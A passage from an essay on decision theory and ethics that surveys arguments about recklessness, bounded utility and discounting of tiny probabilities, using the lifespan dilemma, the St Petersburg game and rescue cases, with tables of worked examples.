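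Tarsney also gives a counterexample to Anteriority. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two starships. Design 1 works if one physical theory is true, and Design 2 works if its rival is true. The theories are equally likely. The first theory implies a vast universe with millions of other civilisations, and the second implies that humanity is almost certainly alone. No individual's chances depend on the choice, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. Tarsney finds it reasonable to prefer Design 2, because intelligent life will then very probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true.

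The example is strong, and nobody can dismiss it as a quirk of infinity, because it doesn't depend on infinitely many outcomes. A defender might answer that people who choose Design 2 care about having a universe that isn't empty, as well as about the people involved. But a rescue captain can have a similar concern. He might care more that somebody survives than how many do, and head for the small island. If he doesn't know who is where, all five people would want him to try for the other island, so an opponent of recklessness has to be willing to act against the interests of everyone involved.

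Kowalczyk's premises also contradict each other when they cover infinite cases. Kowalczyk describes two plans for helping an endless row of people in danger. The first has a 1/3 chance of saving only the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The second saves the same numbers with the same probabilities, but its possible groups start from the second person and don't overlap. The first plan gives every person a better chance of being saved, so it should be better. Yet the plans save equal numbers with equal probabilities, so they should be equally good.

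Tarsney proves a similar contradiction for Anteriority and takes it as further evidence against the principle. If the idea behind the principle doesn't distinguish finite from infinite cases, restricting it to finite ones looks arbitrary. Kowalczyk answers with Galileo's puzzle about whole numbers and squares. The squares can be paired one to one with the whole numbers, which suggests there are equally many, but they are only some of the whole numbers, which suggests there are fewer. On one account, "as many as" has no settled meaning for infinite collections, but that makes no one less confident that three is more than one. "Better" may be similar. It may have several equally good extensions to infinite cases, all of which give the same answer about the rescue boat.

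These arguments bear less directly on a single life. Kowalczyk limits his conclusion to rescues, and to which option is better rather than what anyone ought to do. Tarsney notes that one could replace the people with moments of a life. But the argument would then imply that a sure year is no better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand years, because each possible year has the same chance of being lived. Separate people have separate claims to be saved, but it is doubtful that separate years do. So the argument is much more persuasive when the devil's tickets offer to save people than when they offer years of one's own life.

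### Predictable failure and distrust of intuition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it can be right to choose an option that will predictably fail, although many people treat the reckless choice's near-certain failure as proof that it is a mistake. In the rescue boat case, suppose that one person is on the small island, two trillion are on the large one, and the chance of reaching the large one is one in a trillion. Again, nobody knows who is where. Trying for the large island will almost certainly save no one, but it roughly doubles each person's chance of survival, so everyone has reason to want the captain to try. Predictable failure alone therefore doesn't make a choice wrong. In the lifespan dilemma, though, the person who takes the last ticket gives up something she was sure of having, and doing so improves no one else's chances.

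Defenders also try to explain why the last gamble looks worse than it is. Wilkinson points to experiments in which people treated small probabilities as if they were zero. Mock jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance. Many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people round 1% down to zero, their reaction to one chance in 10^21 is poor evidence of what that chance is worth.

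People may also be insensitive to scale. The devil's tenth ticket is good for ten billion years of life and his last for 10^50,000, but people probably picture the same very long life for both. Someone who does this will find the last ticket absurd, because she notices only that its probability is lower.

Both explanations could also weaken the case for recklessness. If people can't tell a 1% risk from none, their readiness to accept a 0.1% cut in their chance of survival may come from the same habit of rounding down. That readiness is the main support for the premise of minimal trade-offs. So the experiments give some reason to distrust both conflicting intuitions, and no particular reason to favor the reckless one.

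Kowalczyk's more charitable explanation is that people doubt the stated probabilities, with good reason. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If that probability is exact, the donation saves 1.25 lives on average, which is better than saving one life for certain. But with a margin of error of only 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. A rational person should then be unsure whether the donation is better, even if recklessness is true.

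This is plausible for real charities but explains less about the lifespan dilemma. If you average over a symmetrical margin of error, the result is still 1.25 lives, so you should still donate. For someone who counts years, the devil's last ticket isn't a close call, because it would be enormously valuable even if its chance of working were a trillion times lower. The explanation applies only if readers cannot believe the devil at all, which may well be true of many of them, although they are meant to believe him.

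There is also reason to think that nobody can keep every intuition against recklessness. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that satisfying them all conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences don't run in a circle, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Even bounded utility sometimes gives tiny probabilities great weight. Suppose a person whose utility from L years of life is L/(L + 100) expects to live a trillion years but has a small risk of dying within the hour. Another thousand years would raise her utility by about 10^-19, so she would rather lower her risk of early death by 10^-18. In expected lifespan, she would be giving up a thousand years for about half a minute.

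### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Beckstead and Thomas describe a way in which recklessness could win even if it is false. Few people are certain which theory of value is correct, and some philosophers think they should handle this doubt as they handle doubt about the weather, by maximising expected utility. Suppose that each theory in which you have some credence (some degree of belief) ranks simple prospects by the expected value of its own utility function, and that you rank them by the expected value of yours. Suppose also that you prefer A to B whenever every one of these theories ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, originally about combining the preferences of different people, then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories':

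u = α1 × u1 + α2 × u2 + … + αn × un,

where every weight is above zero. If all the theories agree that more of the payoff is better, a single unbounded function in the sum makes the whole sum unbounded. You are then reckless, however little you believe the reckless theory.

For example, let a person's utility for L years be L/(L + 100) plus a trillionth of L. The first term is the bounded scale, and the second represents a theory on which every year counts equally. If the devil offers the trades one at a time, she accepts five and refuses the sixth, just as she would on the bounded scale alone. But if he lets her exchange her fifth ticket directly for the twelfth, which gives a trillion years, the second term adds a full unit of utility. This roughly doubles the value of the prize, while her chance of getting it falls only from 99.5% to 98.8%. She accepts, and then takes every remaining trade.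 A smaller weight on the second term would only delay this, because a tiny fraction of an unbounded quantity is still unbounded.

One could avoid this conclusion by having no credence in any reckless theory, but Beckstead and Thomas think this is hard to justify when every alternative has serious problems. Other responses reject using expected utility to choose between theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend following whichever theory one finds most credible, which lets someone who is 51% confident in a bounded theory ignore a reckless one that she gives 49%. Brian Weatherson doubts that there are any interesting rules about how preferences should reflect this kind of uncertainty. Someone convinced that recklessness is wrong can also take the result as evidence against the method. Beckstead and Thomas regard that as a reasonable response, and they find it unpalatable that a vanishingly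 small credence should settle the matter. Letting it do so gives a tiny probability decisive weight because the stakes are high, which is what opponents of recklessness object to.

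## The case for a limit on how good an outcome can be

Someone who ranks prospects by expected utility must put a limit on utility if they want to refuse the devil's last ticket whatever prizes he offers along the way. Beckstead and Thomas consider such a limit perhaps the most natural explanation of timidity. It is also consistent with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

A limit on utility can reflect how good outcomes are or only an attitude to risk. Someone who thinks every happy year is equally good may still be so averse to gambling that her utility approaches a limit. She would always choose the longer of two happy lives if she could have either for certain. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that a utility function is not up for grabs, because she still wants more life without limit. But she then has to defend her attitude to risk separately, since nothing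 about the extra years explains it.

### Whether more years stop adding value

Beckstead and Thomas credit the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) with the classic statement of the view that extra years have limited value. Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. Williams thought that anyone with a settled character would eventually run out of reasons to go on living. He doubted that someone whose character would keep changing could look forward to the later life as their own.

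Williams's argument works better against wanting to live for ever than against the devil's trades. The devil offers happy years, and if Williams is right, it may be impossible to provide 10^50,000 of them. That doesn't mean the years would be worth little if someone could have them. Tedium would also make a very long life worse than a shorter one, whereas bounded utility requires only that the value of a life level off as it gets longer. And people can enjoy some things, such as food or the company of friends, many times over. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of happy years has a limit.

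Another argument is that the number of different possible experiences is finite. A commenter on Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a LessWrong post, suggested multiplying the greatest possible density of data by the volume of space and time that a person could affect before the universe runs down. The product is finite, so there are finitely many possible futures. One of them must be at least as good as all the others, which makes utility bounded.

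However, the limit may be far too high to help. Suppose a mind has as many possible states as a million billion bits of memory. Each state lasts a second and adds the same value the first time it occurs, but nothing when repeated. The value of a life then stops growing at about 10^(3 × 10^14) years. The devil's last ticket offers only 10^50,000 years, so someone with such a mind accepts all 50,000 trades. Yudkowsky's version has no such physical limit.

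Discounting also produces a limit. If a person gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, an endless life is worth about 100 years at full weight. Vann McGee objected that, on a bounded scale, there must be a date so distant that a person should prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of bliss starting then. With a 1% discount rate and a bar worth one minute of happiness, that date is about 1,800 years away. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, point out that McGee assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of the person's life is like. Someone who values a life of L years at L/(L + 100) can reject this assumption. If she is certain to reach the date, she chooses the thousand years, because they lengthen her life more than the bar does.

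### What surveys of real people show

Hammitt and Tunçel (2015), in *Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains*, studied how people feel about gambles on the length of their lives. They surveyed 1,246 French residents aged 20 to 69 online and analysed the 1,024 who answered all the main questions. Respondents compared three programmes, each of which would add about a month to their life expectancy. The first reduced their risk of dying over the next ten years only. The second cut the risk in every future year by a fixed amount, and the third cut it by a fixed percentage. People who dislike gambling with the length of their lives should rank the programmes in that order, and people who like it should rank them in reverse.

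Only 14% gave the risk-averse ranking, while 16% gave the risk-seeking one. Another 23% were indifferent between all three, as someone who cares only about life expectancy would be. The remaining rankings either were consistent but fit no single attitude (31%) or violated transitivity (15%).

Earlier studies, as Hammitt and Tunçel report them, also disagree.

| Study | People | Finding |
|---|---|---|
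| McNeil and colleagues, 1978 | 14 lung-cancer patients | 12 risk-averse over periods of up to 25 years |
| Pliskin and colleagues, 1980 | 10 Harvard health-policy academics | 2 risk-averse, 4 neutral, 4 risk-seeking |
| Corso and Hammitt, 2001 | 865 members of the public | 14% always risk-averse, 11% always risk-seeking |
| Nielsen and colleagues, 2010 | 129 Newcastle residents aged about 40 | 22% risk-averse, 6% neutral, 23% risk-seeking |

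For many of McNeil's patients, radiation therapy had a higher expected utility than surgery, even though surgery offered a longer life expectancy and a better chance of surviving five years.

One can infer very little from these answers about lives of ten billion years, because the patients were considering periods of up to 25 years and the French respondents a gain of a month. Hammitt and Tunçel also tested the answers against two families of utility function. For a risk-averse person, functions in one family always level off at a limit, while some in the other grow without limit, so one cannot tell from answers about a month which family is right for longer lives.

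Some of the answers may also be unreliable. Of the 448 people who preferred the second French programme to the first, 67 still chose it after the researchers reduced its benefit to zero. Respondents who were indifferent between all three programmes typically finished the survey in about eight minutes, compared with 14 for the whole sample, and Hammitt and Tunçel suspect that many of them rushed.

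### A gamble better than anything it can pay

The strongest arguments for a limit concern what happens when a person without one faces a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes. These arguments don't depend on tedium or surveys.

Suppose that the St Petersburg game pays 2^n happy years if a coin first lands heads on toss n, and that the player values every year equally. Russell and Isaacs work out what the game is worth by first considering a shorter version, which pays nothing unless heads comes up within n tosses. Its value is

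1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + … + 1/2^n × 2^n = n years.

The full game never awards fewer years than the shorter one and sometimes awards more, so for every n it is worth more than n years. The player should therefore prefer the game to any finite number of years, even though she has a 75% chance of winning four or fewer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* observes, this conclusion is absurd but not yet a contradiction.

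Daniel Bernoulli replied in 1738 that extra money is worth less to people who already have more. His reply works only for the original prizes, because if utility is unbounded, one can enlarge the prizes until their utilities grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

Beckstead and Thomas turn the absurdity into a conflict between recklessness and two principles about dominance:

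- Outcome-outcome dominance: if A would turn out at least as well as B no matter what happens, A is at least as good as B.
- Prospect-outcome dominance: if A is better than every possible outcome of B, A is better than B.

They don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, only that she is reckless and that her ranking is transitive.

1. Start with any payoff x0. By recklessness, there is a payoff x1 so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for sure.
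2. In the same way, choose x2 so that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x1 for sure, then x3 so that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x2 for sure, and so on without end.
3. Let G be the gamble that pays x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, x3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
4. G always turns out at least as well as a gamble that pays x2 in the same cases and otherwise nothing. By outcome-outcome dominance, G is at least as good as that 1/4 chance of x2, which is better than x1 for sure. The same reasoning with x3 shows that G is better than x2, and so on.
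5. G is therefore better than every one of its own possible outcomes. By prospect-outcome dominance, G is better than G, which is impossible.

The table gives the first few payoffs for someone who values every year equally and starts from x0 = 1 year.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Happy years | Value of this chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13.1 |
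| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 105.1 |

The chance in each row is worth more by itself than the certainty of the payoff in the row above.

A reckless person has to give up at least one of the two principles. Beckstead and Thomas think the first is even harder to reject than the second. To see what rejecting the second involves, suppose that she holds ticket B for the St Petersburg game and someone else holds ticket A for an independent game with the same rules. Whatever B turns out to pay, she will wish she had A instead. Yet before either game begins, she has no reason to prefer A. (Preferences like these also expose her to losses in a series of trades.)

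A person with bounded utility avoids this problem. If she values L years at L/(L + 100), the original St Petersburg game is worth about 6.6 certain years to her, which is more than a prize of four years and less than a prize of eight.

Christiano reaches a similar contradiction without assuming transitivity. Suppose a lottery gives early death with probability 1/2, a first prize with probability 1/4, a second with probability 1/8, and so on, where each prize is more than twice as good as the one before. The player can then exchange whatever she has drawn for an even chance of the next prize up, with early death otherwise. If she drew death, she gets an even chance of the first prize. Each exchange is an improvement, so the lottery with the exchanges should be better. But the exchanges leave every probability unchanged, so the lottery would have to be better than itself. The chance of the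 first prize is still 1/4 (half of 1/2), the chance of the second is still 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on, and half of all players still die early.

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, Christiano needs only a weaker principle: a mixture of prospects that are all better than some outcome cannot be worse than that outcome, and likewise with "better" and "worse" exchanged. Suppose a lottery has outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives

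0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + 2.53125 − …

Pairing the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on makes every pair negative, so the lottery looks worse than nothing. Leaving the first term on its own and pairing the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on makes every part positive, so the lottery looks better than nothing. Christiano finds this harder to accept than the first result. He thinks someone who gives up even the weaker principle may still be talking about probabilities but is hardly using them to make decisions.

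### Independence with infinitely many possibilities

Russell and Isaacs trace these problems to independence. Suppose two prospects each lead to one item on their own list of further prospects, and corresponding items have the same probability. The first prospect should be better if every item on its list is at least as good as its counterpart and at least one item with a nonzero probability is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions imply this for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs call the extension to infinite lists *Countable Independence*.

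The extended principle rules out any gamble that is better than each of its outcomes. One can describe the St Petersburg game as a list of its outcomes, or as an equally long list with the game itself as every item. Each item on the second list is better than the matching item on the first, so the game would again have to be better than itself.

Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, Countable Independence is equivalent to ordinary independence plus a condition they call *Limitedness*. Limitedness forbids any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. One prospect is "twice as good" as another if a gamble with an even chance of the better prospect or some fixed baseline is at least as good as getting the worse prospect for sure. If the preferences are also continuous in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, they fit an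 ordinary utility function with both an upper and a lower limit.

Without continuity, some outcomes can be infinitely better than others. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who always chooses the greater chance of a trip to the aquarium and considers the chance of a trip to the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy Countable Independence, but no scale of ordinary numbers can represent them. Someone could similarly value an endless life infinitely more than any finite one. That person would still have to stop trading with the devil at some point. If every trade were worth accepting, the value of the prize would have to keep doubling about every 693 trades, which would violate Limitedness.

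Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting ordinary independence apply equally well to the extended principle. For example, people who violate either principle will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant to their choice. Infinitely many possibilities also arise in everyday life. Before you look out of a window, for instance, you have no finite list of everything you might see.

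A defender of unbounded utility can reply by restricting the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, a natural reply to the lifespan dilemma, where every gamble has only two. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, another standard foundation for expected utility, also imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* takes a related approach to these axioms, proposing revised ones that permit unbounded utility and admit games like St Petersburg only as "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians handle functions whose integrals are infinite. So a person can keep a recognisable form of expected utility theory without a limit on utility if she accepts less guidance about some gambles.

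How much guidance she loses depends on how often such gambles arise. One commenter on Christiano's post was content with unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. Christiano replied that his uncertainty about the world already resembles the St Petersburg game, at least when he tries to work out the expected number of happy people. If he is right, someone who cares about that number without limit cannot dismiss these gambles as merely theoretical.

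Russell and Isaacs are unsure what to conclude. They are troubled by an example from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Methuselah says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a dollar, however small the chance, if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. The formal case for a limit is strong, but it relies on principles about infinitely many outcomes that most people have never considered, while Methuselah's preference is easy to understand.

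### Any chance of an infinite payoff

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness about finite payoffs also determines how a person treats infinite ones. Take any number of years x and any probability p above zero. A reckless person prefers a chance p of living some finite number of years y to living x years for sure. If she also thinks that living for ever is better than living y years, she must prefer a chance p of living for ever to x years for sure. She will therefore give up any finite life for any chance of an endless one, however small. Beckstead and Thomas call this *infinity obsession*.

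She is in a worse position than someone who is reckless only about finite prizes, because lowering the probability gives her no reason to refuse unless she becomes certain that the infinite payoff is impossible. With a modest further assumption, she also prefers any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff, however slight, to any finite benefit.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology. They are almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible, and they are right. They can build a magnificent but finite utopia or use their resources to look for an infinite payoff. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably keep looking, even as they grow more confident that they will find nothing.

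An obsession with infinite payoffs might change people's everyday choices less than their reasons for them. Helping humanity survive and flourish is probably the best way to pursue both infinite and finite payoffs. But the main reason not to smoke would be that a longer life gives scientists more time to find you an infinite reward, and the horror of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

Bounded utility avoids these problems if an endless life is assigned the upper limit. If a life of L years has utility L/(L + 100), the limit is 1, and a one-in-a-million chance of living for ever is worth about 53 minutes of certain life.

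### What a limit costs

The first drawback of a limit appears even when the risk stays the same. Suppose a woman with this bounded scale has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, Omega offers to raise the prize to 10^(10^(10^10)) years at the same 80%. She would take the longer life if it were free, but it adds less than 10^-(10^9) to her expected utility. If the penny could instead buy her one more nanosecond before an early death, she would refuse Omega's offer. McGee's complaint therefore applies again once she has some chance of dying early, and she cannot answer it by pointing to the danger of long shots, because her chance of the prize stays at 80%.

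She must also be extremely cautious in gambles at even odds. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice that depends on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, A is better, because one more second of misery matters more than multiplying the happy years by 10^70. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, the scale L/(L + 100) gives the same result once the happy life in A reaches a trillion years. Many people who want to refuse a chance of one in 10^21 would be dismayed that a limit has this consequence.

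Another of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments counts against timidity in general, including bounded utility. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is no better. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of wins save only 999. This looks like a great improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement and betterness is transitive, this last raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong. A defender of the limit has to say that at some point, saving ten times as many lives in 99% of wins does not justify saving one fewer in the other 1%. That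 is much harder to accept about lives than about years.

A limit on badness is even harder to believe, because another year of agony seems no less bad when many years came before it. Suppose S years of suffering have utility −S/(S + 100), which never falls below −1. Someone with this scale would rather take a 99% chance of 10^80 years of suffering than 10,000 years for certain, because the 1% chance of escape matters more to her than the extra years. But if she sets no limit on badness, she is negatively reckless, and Christiano's argument applies in reverse to a lottery whose outcomes get worse without end. Anyone who adopts a limit to satisfy the extended principle of independence therefore needs to limit both goodness and badness.

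Finally, a theory with a limit can still favor long shots. If the best possible life is a trillion times as good as a happy century, a person should give up a certain century for a one-in-a-billion chance of a life 1% as good as the best. Even someone close to her limit can act on remote possibilities, as Beckstead and Thomas show with an imaginary utopia. Its historians have good evidence that life was equally wonderful in the past, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the records are accurate, the world, including its past, is already about as good as it could be, and a modest benefit to everyone alive would add almost nothing. If the conspiracy is real, the world is only middling overall, and helping a few people would make a noticeable difference. The bounded theory can therefore favor a policy that helps a few people only if the unlikely conspiracy is real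 over a policy that helps everyone if it isn't.

Raising the limit would make the benefit to everyone count for more, but would also make the person willing to accept worse odds for a large enough prize. Lowering it would rule out more of those gambles, but would also make her unwilling to take small risks for a much longer life while her own is still fairly short.

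## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

A limit on utility stops the devil's trades by making his later prizes hardly better than his earlier ones. Someone who thinks every happy year counts equally can instead treat a probability of one in 10^21 as zero, which is called *small-probability discounting*. This doesn't change people's values, so Yudkowsky could not object that it puts the utility function up for grabs.

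### From Bernoulli to Monton

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should count cases with a very small probability as zero, as a solution to his own St Petersburg game. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes two early attempts to set a threshold. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Reasonable people ignore that chance, so Buffon thought anything less likely was "morally" impossible, meaning impossible for practical purposes. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's.

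The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). He argued that a rational person may ignore small enough probabilities but doesn't have to. His rule is to drop every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and calculate expected utility as usual.

Smith wanted a definite value for the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which gains alternate with losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and the sum of these terms depends on their order. Ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000 leaves only the first 13 tosses, so the game is worth about 0.73 in any order. The same threshold makes the St Petersburg game worth about 13 happy years.

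Bradley Monton went further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and argued that discounting is required. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, his rule is that people making a decision should first treat small probabilities as zero and only then maximise expected utility. Monton argues that an expected-utility maximiser facing Pascal's mugging would hand over the money if the promised reward were large enough, however unlikely they thought the mugger was to pay. His own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, but he thinks people may choose their own within reason.

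Only Monton's rule clearly applies to the lifespan dilemma. As Kosonen notes, Smith allows that the threshold might not cover gambles with finitely many outcomes, and each ticket Omega or the devil offers has only two outcomes.

### Where a threshold stops the trades

Suppose a woman values every year equally and ignores probabilities below one in 10,000. At first, the threshold makes no difference to her choices, because both the long life and early death are far more likely than that. She accepts every trade until the next one would take her chance of the long life below the threshold. For Omega's trades, this happens when

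0.8 × 0.999999^n = 0.0001, so n = ln 8,000 / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 8,987,192.

She accepts about 8.99 million trades, which lower her chance of survival from 80% to 0.01%, and only then refuses. She never reaches the final gamble, with its one chance in 10^1000, but she will still almost certainly die within the hour.

| Threshold | Omega's trades accepted | Devil's trades accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon's, 1 in 10,000 | 8.99 million | 9,205 |
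| Condorcet's, 1 in 144,768 | 11.66 million | 11,876 |
| Monton's, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 35.01 million | 35,214 |

In each case she ends up with a chance of survival just above her threshold. To stop at 79%, she would need a threshold of 79%, which would also require her to ignore a 78% chance of rain. Any threshold small enough to be called negligible is too low to protect the long life she is likely to have at the start.

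Omega also does not need to proceed in small steps. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, if value is unbounded and the threshold is 0.00001, any sure payoff is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. They see no way to set the threshold so that it rules out all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

Some versions of discounting make the dilemma worse. Kosonen describes a rule that ignores unlikely *states* of the world, meaning ways things could turn out, rather than unlikely outcomes. Each of Omega's trades leaves a person worse off only if the old ticket would have worked and the new one fails, which has a probability of less than one in a million. If she ignores that state, she sees no added risk in any trade. Even someone with the bounded scale L/(L + 100), who would otherwise refuse Omega's first trade, then accepts any trade for which Omega doesn't charge a penny,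 until her chance of survival falls to 0.01%.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending Monton's approach, proposes keeping a running total of the ignored reductions and counting them once the total reaches the threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, this happens after about 125 of Omega's trades, and the person with bounded utility would then stop, having lost very little. But someone who values every year equally would keep trading even with the reductions counted, because each new lifespan is so much longer, and would still end up at 0.01%.

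### The line itself

At the threshold, the woman's preferences become very strange. She would rather have her present chance of a single happy day than a chance of Omega's next lifespan that is smaller by one part in a million. Just above the threshold, avoiding a slight further risk matters infinitely more to her than any increase in the payoff. Beckstead and Thomas call this *threshold timidity* and consider it stranger than ordinary timidity.

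An agent who ignores probabilities below a threshold makes too few distinctions among them. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that agents who exclude unlikely states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk. With Buffon's threshold, such an agent would pay nothing to reduce a one-in-11,000 risk of death to one in a billion.

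Defenders can answer that the threshold is vague, or that the weight given to a probability should fall smoothly to zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends the smooth version. A chance just above the threshold then counts for very little, but Omega can compensate by offering a long enough life. If the agent's utility is unbounded and Omega chooses the lifespans this way, she stops at the same probability as before.

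Monton lets people choose their own thresholds, which is reasonable for decisions about their own lives. Kosonen finds this less reasonable in ethics, where the question is which of two prospects really is better. Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, so a policy that could save many lives might be excellent by Monton's threshold but worthless by Buffon's.

### Splitting an outcome

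Whether a probability is small also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Omega's first ticket gives an 80% chance of a very long life, but that life could go in countless ways, each with a probability far below any of these thresholds. If each way counts as a separate outcome, someone following the rule would ignore all of them.

Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. This works in many cases, but the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) gives an example where it fails. One version of his game pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars from −1 to 9,999. Each of the 10,001 possible results has a probability just under one in 10,000. The average payoff is $4,999 and the most anyone can lose is a dollar, but someone using Buffon's threshold has to ignore every result.

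Someone who ignores results below a probability threshold could lower the threshold until some results count, but that doesn't help when a payoff can be any real number in a range, because each exact payoff then has probability zero. Pruss also considers dropping unlikely results only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but points out that this doesn't settle which ones to drop.

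*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes until their joint probability is large enough to count. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a gamble gives ten million units with probability one in 1.5 million, one unit with the same probability, and otherwise nothing. Neither prize counts alone, but together they are treated as an average prize of about five million units with a probability of 1.33 in a million, which does count. But almost all of that value comes from the ten-million-unit prize, which the rule was meant to exclude because it is so improbable.

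The essay therefore allows people to combine only payoffs of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten. Its author admits that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are similar enough to combine, so the rule ignores all of them. The author replies that no theory gives a sensible value for such a gamble. That may be true, but ignoring every prize is still a poor answer when one is certain to come up.

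### Risks that add up

Buffon's own example shows why it can be dangerous to ignore small risks one at a time. A man with a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. If he ignores the risk every morning, he will never see a reason to make a will.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives a similar example about seatbelts. A driver might ignore the risk of a fatal crash on a one-mile trip but not on a 500-mile journey. He would then wear a seatbelt for the long journey, but not for any of 500 one-mile trips if he considered each separately. According to Kosonen, Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about decisions over time in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), and Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

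This is a good reply for seatbelts, since a driver can adopt a policy for a lifetime of trips, but it doesn't help with the lifespan dilemma. If the woman with Buffon's threshold considers all of Omega's offers together, her best plan is still to accept 8.99 million of them and then stop.

Risks can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there are 20,000 people and the falling bullet is certain to hit one of them. Each person's risk is one in 20,000, which falls below Buffon's threshold. If we ignore that risk, the shot seems better for every individual, even though it is certain to hurt someone.

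Kosonen concludes that someone who discounts small probabilities must reject the principle that an option is better overall whenever it is better for each person. Rejecting it would also remove a premise from Kowalczyk's argument about the rescue boat. But it means that a person may reasonably ignore a risk to herself that nobody should ignore when deciding for the whole crowd.

### Dominance and a repaired rule

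The simple rule also conflicts with dominance. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars as no better than nothing, although the chance costs nothing and might pay off. Both Isaacs and Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), discuss conflicts of this kind. (A *de minimis* principle allows people to ignore, or treat very differently, risks that are small enough.)

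Kosonen shows that the obvious repair, using the ignored outcomes to break ties, isn't enough. The example uses an unrealistically high threshold of 3% to keep the numbers simple.

| Probability | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 49% | $0 | $0 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays $90 more. The chance of $100 is 1% in A and 2% in B, so the rule drops that prize from both. After rescaling the remaining probabilities, A is worth 0.50/0.99 × $10 = $5.05 and B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5.00. The rule therefore ranks A above B, and a tie-breaker would not apply.

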